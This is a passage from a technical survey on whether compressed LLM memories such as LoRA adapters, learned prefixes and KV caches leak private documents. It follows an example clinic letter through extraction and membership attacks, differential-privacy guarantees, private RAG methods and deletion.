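Other work has recovered broader properties of the training data. In *W2T* (2026), a simple classifier used only an adapter's weights to predict attributes of its training data, such as facial features in photographs or emotions in text. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies the subject area of an adapter's training data, even for datasets the classifier was not trained on. This classifier worked better on the adapted model's internal activations and generated text than on statistics of the weights, which is consistent with the success of the Executing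 Writer. Knowing that an adapter was trained on medical data reveals little about any one patient, but it could help a thief choose which of thousands of stolen adapters to attack.

### The Internalizer's recitation test

Some developers train adapters to hold as much of a text as possible. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork that makes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model. They gave the model an adapter and the instruction "Reproduce the document", and trained the hypernetwork until the model could predict the document's tokens. They wanted to store documents efficiently, but the test also measures how much of a text someone could recover.

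The hypernetwork splits a document into chunks of up to 512 tokens and makes a rank-16 block of parameters for each. It then adds one block that doesn't depend on the document. The clinic letter has about 530 tokens, so it would need two chunks and get an adapter of rank 48.

On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it, using only the preceding text and its general language training. The adapter therefore reduced the number of wrong predictions by about 59%.

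These scores use teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token x_t from the true preceding tokens, x₁ to x_{t−1}, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. The score is the share of positions where the model's most probable next token is x_t. If the model predicts "Callahan" instead of "Calloway", one or two tokens count as wrong, and the model then receives the correct name before predicting what follows.

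A thief who has only the adapter can't correct the model in this way. When the model recites freely, it continues from its own output, so a wrong name may reappear throughout the letter or a skipped line may make it lose its place. If errors were spread at random, a model with 84.9% accuracy would get ten tokens in a row right only about 19% of the time:

0.849¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

Real errors tend to cluster, so some passages would come out perfectly and others badly. Devine and colleagues did not measure free recitation, so 84.9% is not the share of a letter that a thief could recover.

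However, teacher forcing resembles an attack by someone who already has part of the text. A former employee who knew the clinic's standard wording could supply it and let the model fill in the rest. The correct token was among the model's five most probable choices 97.8% of the time, so this attacker could also try the other four where the first choice made no sense.

The results also imply a strong signal for membership inference. Perplexity fell from 5.6 without the adapter to 1.7 with it. In bits, the saving per token is

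log₂ 5.6 − log₂ 1.7 ≈ 1.7

or about 900 bits over the whole clinic letter. The earlier experiment with a model fine-tuned on 10,000 texts left only about 45 bits that were specific to a text of similar length. An insurer with a copy of the letter could therefore be almost certain whether an adapter of this kind came from it.

Names and numbers are the hardest tokens to store because the model can't guess them. Devine and colleagues added a penalty that applies only to tokens the model still gets wrong:

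L_train = L + λ L_err

Here L is the average loss over all tokens and L_err is the average over the missed ones. With λ at 1.5, the highest value they used, a missed token counts two and a half times as much as a learned one. They added this weight because later tasks often depend on names and numbers, but it also makes Ms Calloway's phone number more likely to survive compression. They did not score names and numbers separately.

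The method works poorly on documents longer than those it was trained on. The table shows the percentage of tokens it predicted correctly for the same 32 documents, cut to different lengths.

| Length in tokens | With the adapter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.1 | 67.8 |
| 1,024 | 87.3 | 65.7 |
| 4,096 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| 16,384 | 25.4 | 67.6 |

The hypernetwork had never combined more than eight chunks in training. With 16 chunks, the adapter barely helped, and with 32 it made the model far worse. This failure does little to protect privacy, because an adapter that has lost the text is also useless to its owner. Devine and colleagues plan to train on longer documents.

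### Compact caches sent between hospitals

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *LatentDx*, tested a compressed memory designed for medical privacy. Several hospitals help to diagnose a patient with a rare disease, but none of them sends its records. Each hospital's model works as follows:

1. It reads the new patient's symptoms and the record of a similar past patient, which produces a KV cache.
2. It generates 32 vectors, feeding each back as its next input without turning it into words.
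3. It sends only the cache entries for those 32 positions and two markers to the hospital making the diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues trained a small layer that shapes these vectors. The training rewarded only the right diagnosis for the new patient, so it did not directly encourage the vectors to preserve the past patient's record.

They assumed an attacker who intercepts this compact block and knows the models. In the simplest attacks, the attacker loaded the block into the model and asked for the past patient's record. The most successful of these prompts also described the record's layout and asked for the disease and symptoms. With Qwen3-4B, it revealed the disease in 20% of cases from the compact block, compared with 89% from the full cache. It revealed the disease no more often from the other two models' compact blocks.

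Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they trained attackers on other blocks from the same system. The table gives the range across the three models. For comparison, the trained attackers also guessed without intercepting anything, using only side information such as the new patient's symptoms.

| Attack and score | Nothing intercepted | Full cache | Compact block |
|---|---|---|---|
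| Prompt with the record's layout: disease found | 0.00 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.05–0.20 |
| Trained classifier: disease found | 0.17 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Trained decoder: disease found | 0.27 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Trained decoder: symptoms, F1 score | 0.21–0.24 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Membership inference: true members found at 1% false alarms | 0.00 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.02–0.17 |

The trained decoder identified the disease about twice as often as the best prompt did. Much of this was guesswork, since the decoder was right 27% of the time without the block. Intercepting the block raised its accuracy on the disease by 11 to 13 percentage points and its symptom score by at most 0.04. The block therefore leaked information, but far less than the full cache did.

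Lack of space does not explain the difference. The prompts averaged 162 to 189 tokens, so each position in the compact block represented only about five tokens, and a block took up 4 to 13 megabytes. Other researchers have fitted whole pages into a single vector by training it to reproduce them, but LatentDx's training did not reward storing text that way.

The records in the main test were lists of standard symptom terms with a disease label, and the attacks targeted only those. The results therefore don't show whether an attack could recover Ms Calloway's name or phone number. LatentMAS, another system in the same comparison, also sends vectors instead of words, but it includes the full cache and leaked about as much as the cache alone.

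### Why recovery ranged from 1% to over 90%

The next table compares the attacks on the text itself. The percentages measure different things, so only large differences mean much.

| Memory | What training rewarded | Size | Attack | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilledPRAG adapter | Answering like a model with the text | Rank 2 | Decoders given the parameters | At most 9% of word pairs |
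| Skill adapter, hypernetwork | Storing the skill; in one version, later also performing tasks | Rank 8 | Executing Writer | 39–44% of instructions |
| Skill adapter, recitation | Printing the skill | Rank 64 | Executing Writer | 90–93% of prose |
| Skill adapter, context distillation | Answering as if the skill were present | Rank 16 or 64 | Executing Writer | 1–2% of prose |
| Internalizer adapter | Reciting the document | Rank 32 to 144 | Prediction from the true preceding text | 85% of tokens, 63% without the adapter |
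| LatentDx block | Naming the right disease | 34 cache positions | Trained decoder | 38–40% of diseases, 27% without the block |

The training objective made the clearest difference. Swadha and colleagues tested recitation and distillation with the same base model, skills and writers, and recovery was over 90% with recitation but under 2% with distillation. Later training may not remove text an adapter has already learned to store. One version of their hypernetwork learned to store documents before training further on agent tasks, and the writer still recovered 39% of the instructions from its adapters. Devine and colleagues plan a similar sequence, with recitation first, then training on practical tasks.

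Adapter size mattered less. The recitation adapters reproduced their documents exactly at every rank from 16 to 64, but the Executing Writer recovered only 80% to 84% of the prose at rank 16, so the smaller adapters were harder to read even though they held the same text. Raising the rank of the distilled adapters made almost no difference. DistilledPRAG's low score may be partly due to size, since a single rank-2 adapter has to serve all the retrieved documents at once.

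A document's length had little effect if the adapter grew with it. The Internalizer's accuracy fell by only six percentage points as documents grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. The 530-token clinic letter is within that range, so its length would do little to protect it.

The results also depended on how much effort the attackers put in. Swadha and colleagues would have found almost nothing in the hypernetwork's adapters if they had only read the parameters as data, and someone could then have wrongly concluded that the adapters hid their documents. Chen and colleagues' T5 decoder read the parameters as data, the approach that failed in that comparison. They say they also fed the adapter's parameters to their Llama decoder, but it is unclear whether that decoder ran the adapter as DistilledPRAG does.

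A failed attack is better evidence if the same attack succeeds where the information is known to be present. Wang and colleagues' decoder found the disease in at least 95% of full caches, so its low score on compact blocks probably means that the blocks contain less information about the disease, or at least that the information is harder to extract. Chen and colleagues report no such check for their decoders. They also don't report a score with the wrong adapter, so some of the 9% may come from common word pairs such as "of the".

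Even a well-checked failure to recover documents applies only to the attacks that were tried. KV-Cloak withstood every attack its designers tried, but other researchers later found one that worked.

### A useful memory answers the thief too

An attacker who has the adapter and the base model does not need to rebuild the document, because they can ask the questions its owner would ask. Suppose the memory answers a question q correctly with probability u(q), while the base model alone would guess right with probability g(q). The attacker runs the same model with the same adapter and gets the same answers. The attacker's chance of learning the fact is therefore at least u(q), and the memory adds

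u(q) − g(q)

to what they could have guessed. Better compression that preserves u(q) does nothing to lower this figure. It may remove every sentence of the clinic letter, but if the nurse can still learn the diagnosis from the adapter, so can the thief.

Protections built into the clinic's system don't help once the files are stolen, because the thief's copy has no access check, output filter or limit on the number of questions. The thief can also rewrite any instruction not to disclose private details. Keeping the base model secret would help against an outsider, but not against a provider that holds both the model and the adapter, as the cloud server does in DistilledPRAG.

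A learned prefix can help a model answer questions about a patient's record much more accurately. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a separate prefix for each of 20 fictional patients, whose records averaged 11,700 tokens. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 37.5% of five-option multiple-choice questions without any record, 87.4% with the full text of the right record, and 77% to 81% with the patient's prefix, even when the prefix was 100 times shorter than the record.

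The answers depended on the patient's own prefix. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded a random selection of prefixes, accuracy was 78% to 87% for patients whose prefix was included and 27% to 31% for the others. They ran these tests to measure usefulness, but a thief with the same files could ask the same questions. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes them easier than open questions about an unknown patient, so a thief's accuracy may differ.

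A thief may not know what to ask. Swadha and colleagues tested a similar situation with an AI agent that compared the base model's outputs with and without an adapter, then described what the adapter had added. One adapter made the model convert commands for the software tool Docker into configuration files, following conventions that nobody could guess. After two to four trial inputs, the agent wrote instructions that let the base model produce the exact file in 26% of cases. Instructions based on a different adapter never produced the exact file.

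In another test, Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to play a household game with one arbitrary habit, such as typing "inventory" just before the winning move. The agent identified the habit in 10 of 12 sessions. The adapter added little when the behaviour was easy to guess, as in ordinary play, where instructions written from the right adapter led to wins in 58% of games, compared with 52% for instructions from a wrong one. A patient's diagnosis and phone number are more like the arbitrary habit, because they can't be guessed from general knowledge.

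With the clinic letter's adapter, the thief could first ask "Who is this patient?" and "What condition does she have?", then repeat the questions with the base model alone and with another letter's adapter. If only the clinic letter's adapter produces "Ines Calloway" and "temporal lobe epilepsy", and does so however the thief words the questions, the answers very likely come from the letter. The thief could then ask about the seizures and the change of medication.

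### What compression might still protect

The argument from usefulness applies only to what the memory can answer. It doesn't show whether a thief could recover the neurologist's exact wording, or details that no training question covered. Context distillation may protect the wording fairly well, judging by the 1% to 2% that Swadha and colleagues recovered from distilled adapters. If the letter included a tactless remark about how Ms Calloway was coping, a thief might learn the gist of the remark but be unable to quote it.

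Her phone number could also be safe if the training questions covered only her illness. Hardalov and colleagues found that the questions generated for earlier Cartridges tended to cover general commentary and leave out details such as figures in tables. Exact figures are also harder to compress. The model scored 66.8 with the full text on questions about financial reports, which require exact numbers from tables. It scored 62.7 with a prefix half as long as the report, and only 23.0 with one 100 times shorter than the report. Accuracy on the patient records fell by just four percentage points between the same two levels of compression.

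This protection may not last, because developers want memories to keep such details. Hardalov and colleagues changed how they generate questions so that training would cover more of each document's facts.

The document's opening may be at greater risk than the rest because each of these prefixes, like the original Cartridges, starts as the KV cache of that opening, and some of the text might survive training. A prefix half as long as the clinic letter would start as the KV cache of the letter's first half.

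Hardalov and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how much personal or confidential content someone could extract from a trained prefix. They advise organisations to control access to the prefixes as strictly as access to the documents. Swadha and colleagues warn that a company releasing only an adapter should not assume the skill behind it stays private.

The clinic could keep the phone number out of the training text and store it in its ordinary records, behind an access check. Then the adapter could not reveal it, and the family doctor could still look it up. The diagnosis would have to stay in the adapter, since the nurse searches for it.

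## What can be guaranteed mathematically?

A mathematical guarantee, unlike a failed attack, also covers attacks that nobody has tried. A memory's limited capacity guarantees a limit on how much it can leak, but most memories have ample room for a phone number. Differential privacy, which Mori and colleagues used for their synthetic documents, limits how much any single document can affect what other people see. It does this by adding randomness, which also hides the kind of detail that a personal memory is supposed to recall.

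### What differential privacy says about one letter

Let D be the clinic's collection of letters and D′ the same collection without Ms Calloway's letter. A procedure M turns a collection into something that others can observe, such as an answer or an adapter. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of collections that differ in one document and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

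The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. The probabilities come only from the procedure's random choices, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how much computing power they have.

If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, including the letter can make an output at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1 it can make an output up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10 up to about 22,000 times. If the insurer who has a copy of the letter accepts false alarms for 1% of absent letters, no attack can detect more than 2.7% of the letters that are present at ε = 1. At ε = 10 and the same false-alarm rate, the guarantee does not rule out an attack that detects more than 99.9% of them.

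δ allows for rare failures, which can be serious. A procedure that publishes each letter in full with probability δ, independently of the others, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With 200,000 letters and δ = 10⁻⁴, it would publish about 20 of them. A sensible δ is therefore much smaller than one divided by the number of documents.

Anything computed from the output alone has the same guarantee, so a thief can't weaken it by analysing a private adapter. But if the system goes back to the original letters for each answer, the values of ε and δ add up, so the guarantee weakens with each answer.

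The guarantee also applies to each document separately, and a patient may have many. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of private RAG, gives the general rule, which multiplies ε by the number of documents. If Ms Calloway had 20 letters in a store with ε = 10, her ε would be 200 under this rule. Her δ would rise even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴ for one letter, two letters give a δ of about 2.2, which is meaningless because no probability exceeds 1.

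### Why compression alone gives no guarantee

An encoder that makes no random choices always computes the same parameters from the same documents. Call it g, and suppose that adding Ms Calloway's letter changes its output, so that g(D) ≠ g(D′). Let S contain only the output g(D). Then

Pr[g(D) ∈ S] = 1 and Pr[g(D′) ∈ S] = 0

Putting these into the definition gives 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. The term e^ε · 0 is zero for any finite ε, so δ would have to be at least 1.

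The argument holds for a memory of any size, even a single bit, as long as adding the letter changes the memory. The only exception is an encoder that gives the same output for every two collections that differ in one document. Any collection can be built from an empty one by adding one document at a time, so such an encoder would give the same output for all collections and store no information about them.

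MAC and Doc-to-LoRA compute their parameters in this way when they encode a document. An insurer that had the letter, the encoder and the stolen memory could encode the letter again and look for the same numbers. Small rounding differences between computers would do little to hide a match.

The argument is about whether a thief can tell that a letter is in the memory, which doesn't mean the thief can read it. The version of MAC that stores each document in 27 bytes doesn't meet the definition, even though most letters are too long to fit in 27 bytes.

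### Does the randomness in LoRA protect documents?

Training a LoRA adapter involves chance because the matrix A normally starts with random numbers, while B starts with zeros. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi suggested in 2024 that this randomness might provide some privacy without extra noise. They argued that LoRA's updates behave like those of private training in certain networks with very wide layers.

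Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, tested this idea mathematically. They studied a variant of LoRA that keeps A at its random starting values and trains only B. If G is the change that ordinary training would make to a weight matrix, this variant makes the change

G M, where M = AᵀA

M is random, so the same training data can produce different results. Hu and colleagues asked whether this randomness hides the replacement of one training record with another.

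It can do so when G is a single row of numbers, scaled to length 1. The condition is that replacing one record barely changes the row's direction. Hu and colleagues measure this by ρ, the smallest cosine between the rows from any two collections that differ in one record. They prove a guarantee without added noise if

ρ > t / √(r + t²)

Here r is the rank and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on r and the chosen failure probability. At rank 16, with t at the 99th percentile (about 2.58), ρ must exceed 0.54. The resulting δ is more than 0.03, which is far too large for a store of thousands of letters. A smaller δ requires a larger ρ.

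The value of ρ depends on the data, and LoRA does not raise it. If the row is an average over n records, 1 − ρ is typically proportional to 1/n², so the condition is easy to meet with thousands of records. An adapter made from one letter has n = 1, and replacing that letter could turn the row in any direction. The guarantee also covers only the collections for which ρ was calculated.

The guarantee fails completely for real updates because they have many rows. The same random M multiplies every row, and M is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. Suppose an observer sees Y = GM and knows that G is one of two candidates. Multiplying Y by the transpose of the right candidate gives GMGᵀ, which is always symmetric. The wrong candidate almost never gives a symmetric result. With a single row, the product is one number, which is always symmetric, so the observer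 can't use this test to tell the candidates apart.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for some pair of neighbouring collections, an event has probability 1 with one collection and 0 with the other. Differential privacy therefore fails for every finite ε and every δ below 1, as it does with a deterministic encoder. The result extends to ordinary LoRA because its first training step has the same form.

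Hu and colleagues also tested a membership attack on image classifiers trained with LoRA, in 2,000 trials at ranks from 16 to 512. The AUC was above 0.99 at every rank. Ran and colleagues' attacks on language models were much less accurate after ordinary training, but Hu and colleagues assumed a far stronger attacker. Their attacker knows every training record except one and can choose that record to be easy to detect. Differential privacy has to hold even against this attacker, but LoRA may still make weaker attacks harder.

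LoRA's randomness becomes useful once training also adds noise. When a fixed difference between two updates is randomly projected to rank r, it keeps on average only r/d of its squared length, where d is the layer's width. At rank 8 and width 4,096, that is about 0.2%, so less noise can hide the difference. In a test on photographs, Hu and colleagues' method was more accurate than standard private training at small values of ε, but equally accurate or slightly less accurate at larger values.

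### Training an adapter with noise

The standard method of private training is called DP-SGD. *PRISM* (2026) describes its use with LoRA, where each training step works as follows:

1. The computer calculates a gradient for each training example separately. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that this example would make to the adapter.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C.
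3. It adds the gradients together, along with random noise in proportion to C.
4. It changes the adapter by the noisy result.

Step 2 limits how much one letter can change the adapter, and the noise hides a change of that size. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the method for learned prefixes.

Making the adapter smaller doesn't by itself lower ε. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a paper on image models, includes a theorem that LoRA and full-model training have the same standard guarantee if they use the same C, noise, number of steps and share of examples per step. A small adapter can still be more accurate at the same ε, because training adds noise to fewer numbers. *PrivMedChat* (2026) gives this reason for using LoRA in a private medical chatbot, and *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (Dadsetan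 and Rudzicz, 2025) also finds low-rank models better suited to private training.

Private training works when many examples push the adapter in the same direction, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same. An adapter trained on one letter has no other gradients to add. For a single step with ε just below 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a standard formula requires noise of about 6.9C in every parameter. A rank-8 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, so the noise would be about 1,750 times as long as the letter's gradient.

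*JUMP* (2026) measured how much privacy protection worsens the predictions of a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained adapters of the same size on scientific papers, varying only the noise. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Training | Perplexity | AUC of the membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |
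| ε = 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| ε = 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| ε = 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |
| ε = 0.01 | 55.77 | 0.529 |

Even weak guarantees stopped this attack almost completely. But at ε = 0.01, the measured AUC was 0.529, while the definition allows only about 0.5025 on a fair test. The excess could be due to chance, a difference between the two sets of papers, or an error in calculating ε. The researchers say these runs should not serve as a certification.

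Perplexity can also fail to reveal factual errors. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then prompted the model to write articles about AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 37.7% of the claims when the adapters were trained without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% for the original model, which was not trained on the articles.

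The private models invented false details instead of leaving gaps. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model learned a fact only after several repetitions, and with stricter settings it did not learn facts even when they were repeated far more often. An adapter trained privately on the clinic's archive might therefore describe epilepsy treatment fairly well but give the wrong drug when asked about Ms Calloway.

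### Private answers from a document store

A clinic can also leave its letters as they are and add the noise when it answers. Koga and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, DPSparseVoteRAG, in 2024. As Zhang describes it, the system writes each token as follows:

1. It splits the retrieved letters at random into groups and has the model propose a next token from each group. The model also proposes one without any letters.
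2. A noisy count tests whether enough groups agree with the proposal made without letters. If so, the system uses that token.
3. Otherwise, it chooses a token at random, strongly favouring those with many votes, and this uses up part of the allowed ε.

Suppose a nurse asks which drug the clinic's epilepsy patients usually take. If 35 of 50 groups propose the same drug, removing one letter changes at most one vote and hardly affects the answer. If the nurse asks which drug Ms Calloway takes, only one group contains the information, and the other 49 outvote it.

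This method's guarantee covers only one answer. With ε = 10 for each answer, 100 questions give a total ε of up to 1,000. More sophisticated ways of adding up the privacy loss barely help at such large values.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, therefore gave each document its own budget. In their system, MURAG, a question uses up part of a document's budget only if the document's relevance exceeds a fixed threshold. When the budget is spent, the system stops using that document. If each answer costs ε_q and a document may contribute to M answers, then

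total ε ≤ M · ε_q

however many questions people ask. Wu and colleagues set M to 1 and answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10. In most of their tests, the answers were better than those of the same model without documents. Treating each question separately needed a total above 1,000 to do as well. On medical dialogues, MURAG lowered the AUC of Naseh and colleagues' membership attack from about 0.6 to 0.5.

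*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the privacy loss further with a system called SparsePay-RAG. It groups the documents under public topics and searches only the relevant groups. It consults documents only when the model's prediction of the next token seems uncertain without them, and it limits and averages the changes they make to the model's predictions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard test whose answers are in Wikipedia. Each value of ε covers all 100 questions together.

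| Model | No documents | MURAG, ε = 1 | MURAG, ε = 10 | SparsePay-RAG, ε = 1 | SparsePay-RAG, ε = 10 | Ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 31 | 17 | 39 | 40 | 51 | 60 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 26 | 20 | 29 | 36 | 42 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 66 | 76 | 75 | 78 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 63 | 78 | 83 | 85 | 85 |

SparsePay-RAG clearly helped the two small models. Mistral did no better with it than with no documents, and Llama gained four questions at ε = 1. In a membership test on medical dialogues with ε = 1, SparsePay-RAG reduced the AUC from 0.717 to 0.503. Sun and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only the text of the answers, so someone could still learn something from how long the system takes to respond.

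These questions favor private methods, because many Wikipedia passages may support the same answer and the larger models already know many answers. The medical test is closer to the clinic's situation but shows little about recall. It measured how close each answer was in meaning to a doctor's reply, and Llama scored 0.78 even without documents, compared with 0.83 with ordinary RAG.

Document budgets are also a problem when people keep asking about the same thing. With M = 1, Ms Calloway's letter would be unavailable after the first question that used it. In a simple model by Zhang, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of being used up after about 70 questions. A document relevant to a quarter of questions reaches that point in fewer than three. Wu and colleagues suggest storing earlier answers and searching those as well, which does not increase ε.

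### How to read a reported ε

The same ε can describe very different protection, depending on whether it covers one answer or many. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each question 80 times, once per retrieved document, and releases only words that are common across the 80 answers. A phone number that appears in only one document would almost never be released. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.2 3B, the F1 score was 21.67 without documents and 25.18 at ε = 8. But this ε covers a single answer, so the total for 100 questions could reach 800, compared with 10 for MURAG.

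Zhang found no argument in the papers surveyed that ε = 10, the most common setting, is safe in practice. The methods start to become useful at roughly this setting. Membership attacks on two systems using it had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53, although the definition allows AUCs up to 0.99995. The low AUCs are evidence only about those systems and attacks, and a better attack could succeed without violating the guarantee.

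A method with no stated guarantee can look better in such tests than one with a guarantee. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) compared a projection method with DPSparseVoteRAG on the Enron emails, using GPT-2. Ordinary RAG leaked 13 items. The projection method leaked none and had a perplexity of 2.89, almost the same as ordinary RAG's. DPSparseVoteRAG leaked two items at ε = 20 and none at stricter settings, but its perplexity reached 42.17 at ε = 1. The projection method's result covers only one attack, so a different attack might still extract items.

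### Private answers do not protect stolen files

MURAG and SparsePay-RAG keep the original letters and read them to answer each question. Their guarantees protect against people who see only the answers. Someone who copies the store gets every letter, whatever the value of ε.

To make the files themselves private, the system has to add the noise before storing them. Private training does this for an adapter, and DP-SynRAG, Mori and colleagues' method, does it for synthetic documents. A thief can then ask unlimited questions or analyse every stored number without raising ε. The clinic would also have to delete the original letters or keep them elsewhere, since the guarantee doesn't hold if a thief obtains them.

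| Method | What the guarantee covers | What a thief finds in the store |
|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | The original documents |
| MURAG and SparsePay-RAG | All answers together | The original documents |
| DP-SynRAG | The synthetic documents and all answers from them | Synthetic documents |
| Adapter trained with DP-SGD | The adapter and all its answers | The adapter |
| ScoreShield | One set of similarity scores | The original embeddings |

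*ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds noise to the scores users see for how closely stored items match a query. It leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the inversion attacks on stolen embeddings still work.

Even if a system's answers are private, the guarantee is lost if it also shows its sources. As Zhang explains, a system without Ms Calloway's letter could never display it. If a system with the letter always displays it in reply to some question, δ must be at least 1 under the definition. Displaying one of several real letters at random doesn't help, because each letter's probability of appearing still can't exceed δ. Many doctors would want to check the original wording, but a private system could not show it.

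### The conflict with recall

Suppose a memory answers a question about Ms Calloway correctly 90% of the time if it contains her letter, and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Let S be the set of correct answers. The definition then requires

0.90 ≤ e^ε · 0.01 + δ

With δ near zero, e^ε must be at least 90, so ε must be at least ln 90, or about 4.5. Better engineering can't lower this figure, because it follows from the two success rates alone. In general, if u is the chance of a correct answer with the letter and g the chance without it,

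ε ≥ ln((u − δ) / g)

A small ε therefore keeps an attacker from gaining much from the memory, but only by keeping the owner from gaining much too.

The next table applies the formula to different facts, again with δ near zero. The last two columns give the highest recall that the definition allows.

| Fact | Chance without the letter | Lowest ε for 90% recall | Highest recall at ε = 1 | Highest recall at ε = 10 |
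|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that is right 1% of the time by guessing | 1 in 100 | 4.5 | 2.7% | Over 99.9% |
| One of 1,000 equally likely diagnoses | 1 in 1,000 | 6.8 | 0.27% | Over 99.9% |
| A ten-digit phone number | 1 in 10 billion | 22.9 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 450,000 |

At ε = 10, then, the definition puts no useful limit on disclosing the diagnosis, but it would protect the phone number well, provided δ is extremely small. Several of the private RAG methods use a δ of 10⁻⁴, which would by itself allow a system to reveal the number once in 10,000 attempts.

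Recalling more facts requires a larger ε. If the memory must recall ten unrelated facts from the letter, and its success rate on each is 90% with the letter and 1% without it, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰ with the letter and 0.01¹⁰ without it, so ε must be at least 10 × ln 90, or about 45. An output could then be more than 10¹⁹ times as likely with the letter as without it, so the guarantee would give almost no protection against an attacker.

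Adding other people's letters doesn't remove the conflict. They help with questions whose answers are similar across many patients, because the memory can then answer nearly as well without any one letter. If 500 patients respond well to a drug, removing Ms Calloway's letter changes little, so u and g are almost equal and ε can be small. The other letters don't help with a question about her phone number, because none of them contains it.

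Differential privacy also doesn't distinguish between readers. It limits what the nurse learns about Ms Calloway as much as what a thief learns, although the nurse needs the information to do her job. Access control and encryption can give the letter to the nurse and refuse it to others. A clinic could combine the two approaches, using an adapter trained with differential privacy for patterns across patients and an encrypted store with access checks for individual letters.

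### A weaker guarantee against extraction

Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee to keep a model more accurate. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) divides the training data into two parts and trains a separate model on each. It then combines the two models' predictions so that the result stays close to both. If Ms Calloway's letter is in only one part, the other model wasn't trained on it and can't have memorised her number.

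The simplest way to combine the models takes the lower of their two probabilities for each token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a guarantee of the form

p(y | x) ≤ e^k · pᵢ(y | x)

where p is the combined model, pᵢ is either of the two models, x is the text so far and y is the next token. A small k means that the combined model is hardly more likely to produce a memorised token than the model that never saw it.

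In practice, k can be large. Suppose one model has memorised a digit and gives it a probability of 0.91, with 0.01 for each of the other nine. The other model gives every digit 0.1. The lower of the two probabilities is 0.1 for the memorised digit and 0.01 for each of the others, and these add up to 0.19. After rescaling, the memorised digit has a probability of 0.1 / 0.19, or 53%.

Segal and colleagues reduce this effect by comparing each probability with the model's typical probability for a token, so a single high value affects the result less. Their full method also resets most tokens to the original model's values before combining, keeping only the ten most important changes from each trained model.

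The test used invented names paired with random ten-digit identity numbers. An attacker who gave one unprotected model a name recovered the whole number 73% of the time. Taking the lower of the original probabilities reduced this to 15%, and the full method reduced it to less than 0.1%. On three other kinds of text, the protected model predicted the next token of new texts at least as well as the unprotected one.

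The protected model still leaked some training text. When the attacker supplied the beginning of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the model predicted the next token correctly 46% of the time, compared with 84% for the unprotected model and 38% for abstracts outside the training data.

The guarantee depends on at least one of the two models having been trained on neither the document nor another with the same content. If Ms Calloway's number appeared in several letters, the clinic would have to put all those letters in the same part. The formulas limit how much training on the letter can raise a token's probability. To treat this as a limit on every extraction attack, we must also assume that comparing these probabilities is the attacker's best strategy.

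The method also assumes that the attacker sees only the combined model's predictions. A thief who stole the two models could directly query the one trained on the letter. The combined model also suppresses facts that only one of the two has learned, so the family doctor could not use it to look up Ms Calloway's number either.

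## Can a compressed document be deleted, and is it still personal data?

If a clinic compresses a letter into its own adapter or learned prefix, it can delete the letter by deleting that file and every other copy. If it trains the same parameters on several patients' letters, no part of those parameters belongs to one patient, and the clinic may have to retrain the memory to remove a letter. Under European Union law, a memory built to answer questions about a named patient is almost certainly still personal data, so the patient's rights extend to it.

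### How deletion works for each form of storage

Suppose Ms Calloway moves to another clinic and asks the old one to delete the neurologist's letter. If the clinic stores the letter as a text record, it deletes the record. If it uses the system of Zheng and colleagues, which keeps one adapter per document, it deletes the letter's adapter and the others work as before.

Tack and colleagues' MAC also stores a separate item for each document and merges these items only when a question arrives. After the clinic removes the 24 vectors made from the letter, no later answer can draw on them. With a large bank, however, MAC merges the vectors in groups and then merges the results. A system that kept these intermediate results for reuse would have to discard them too.

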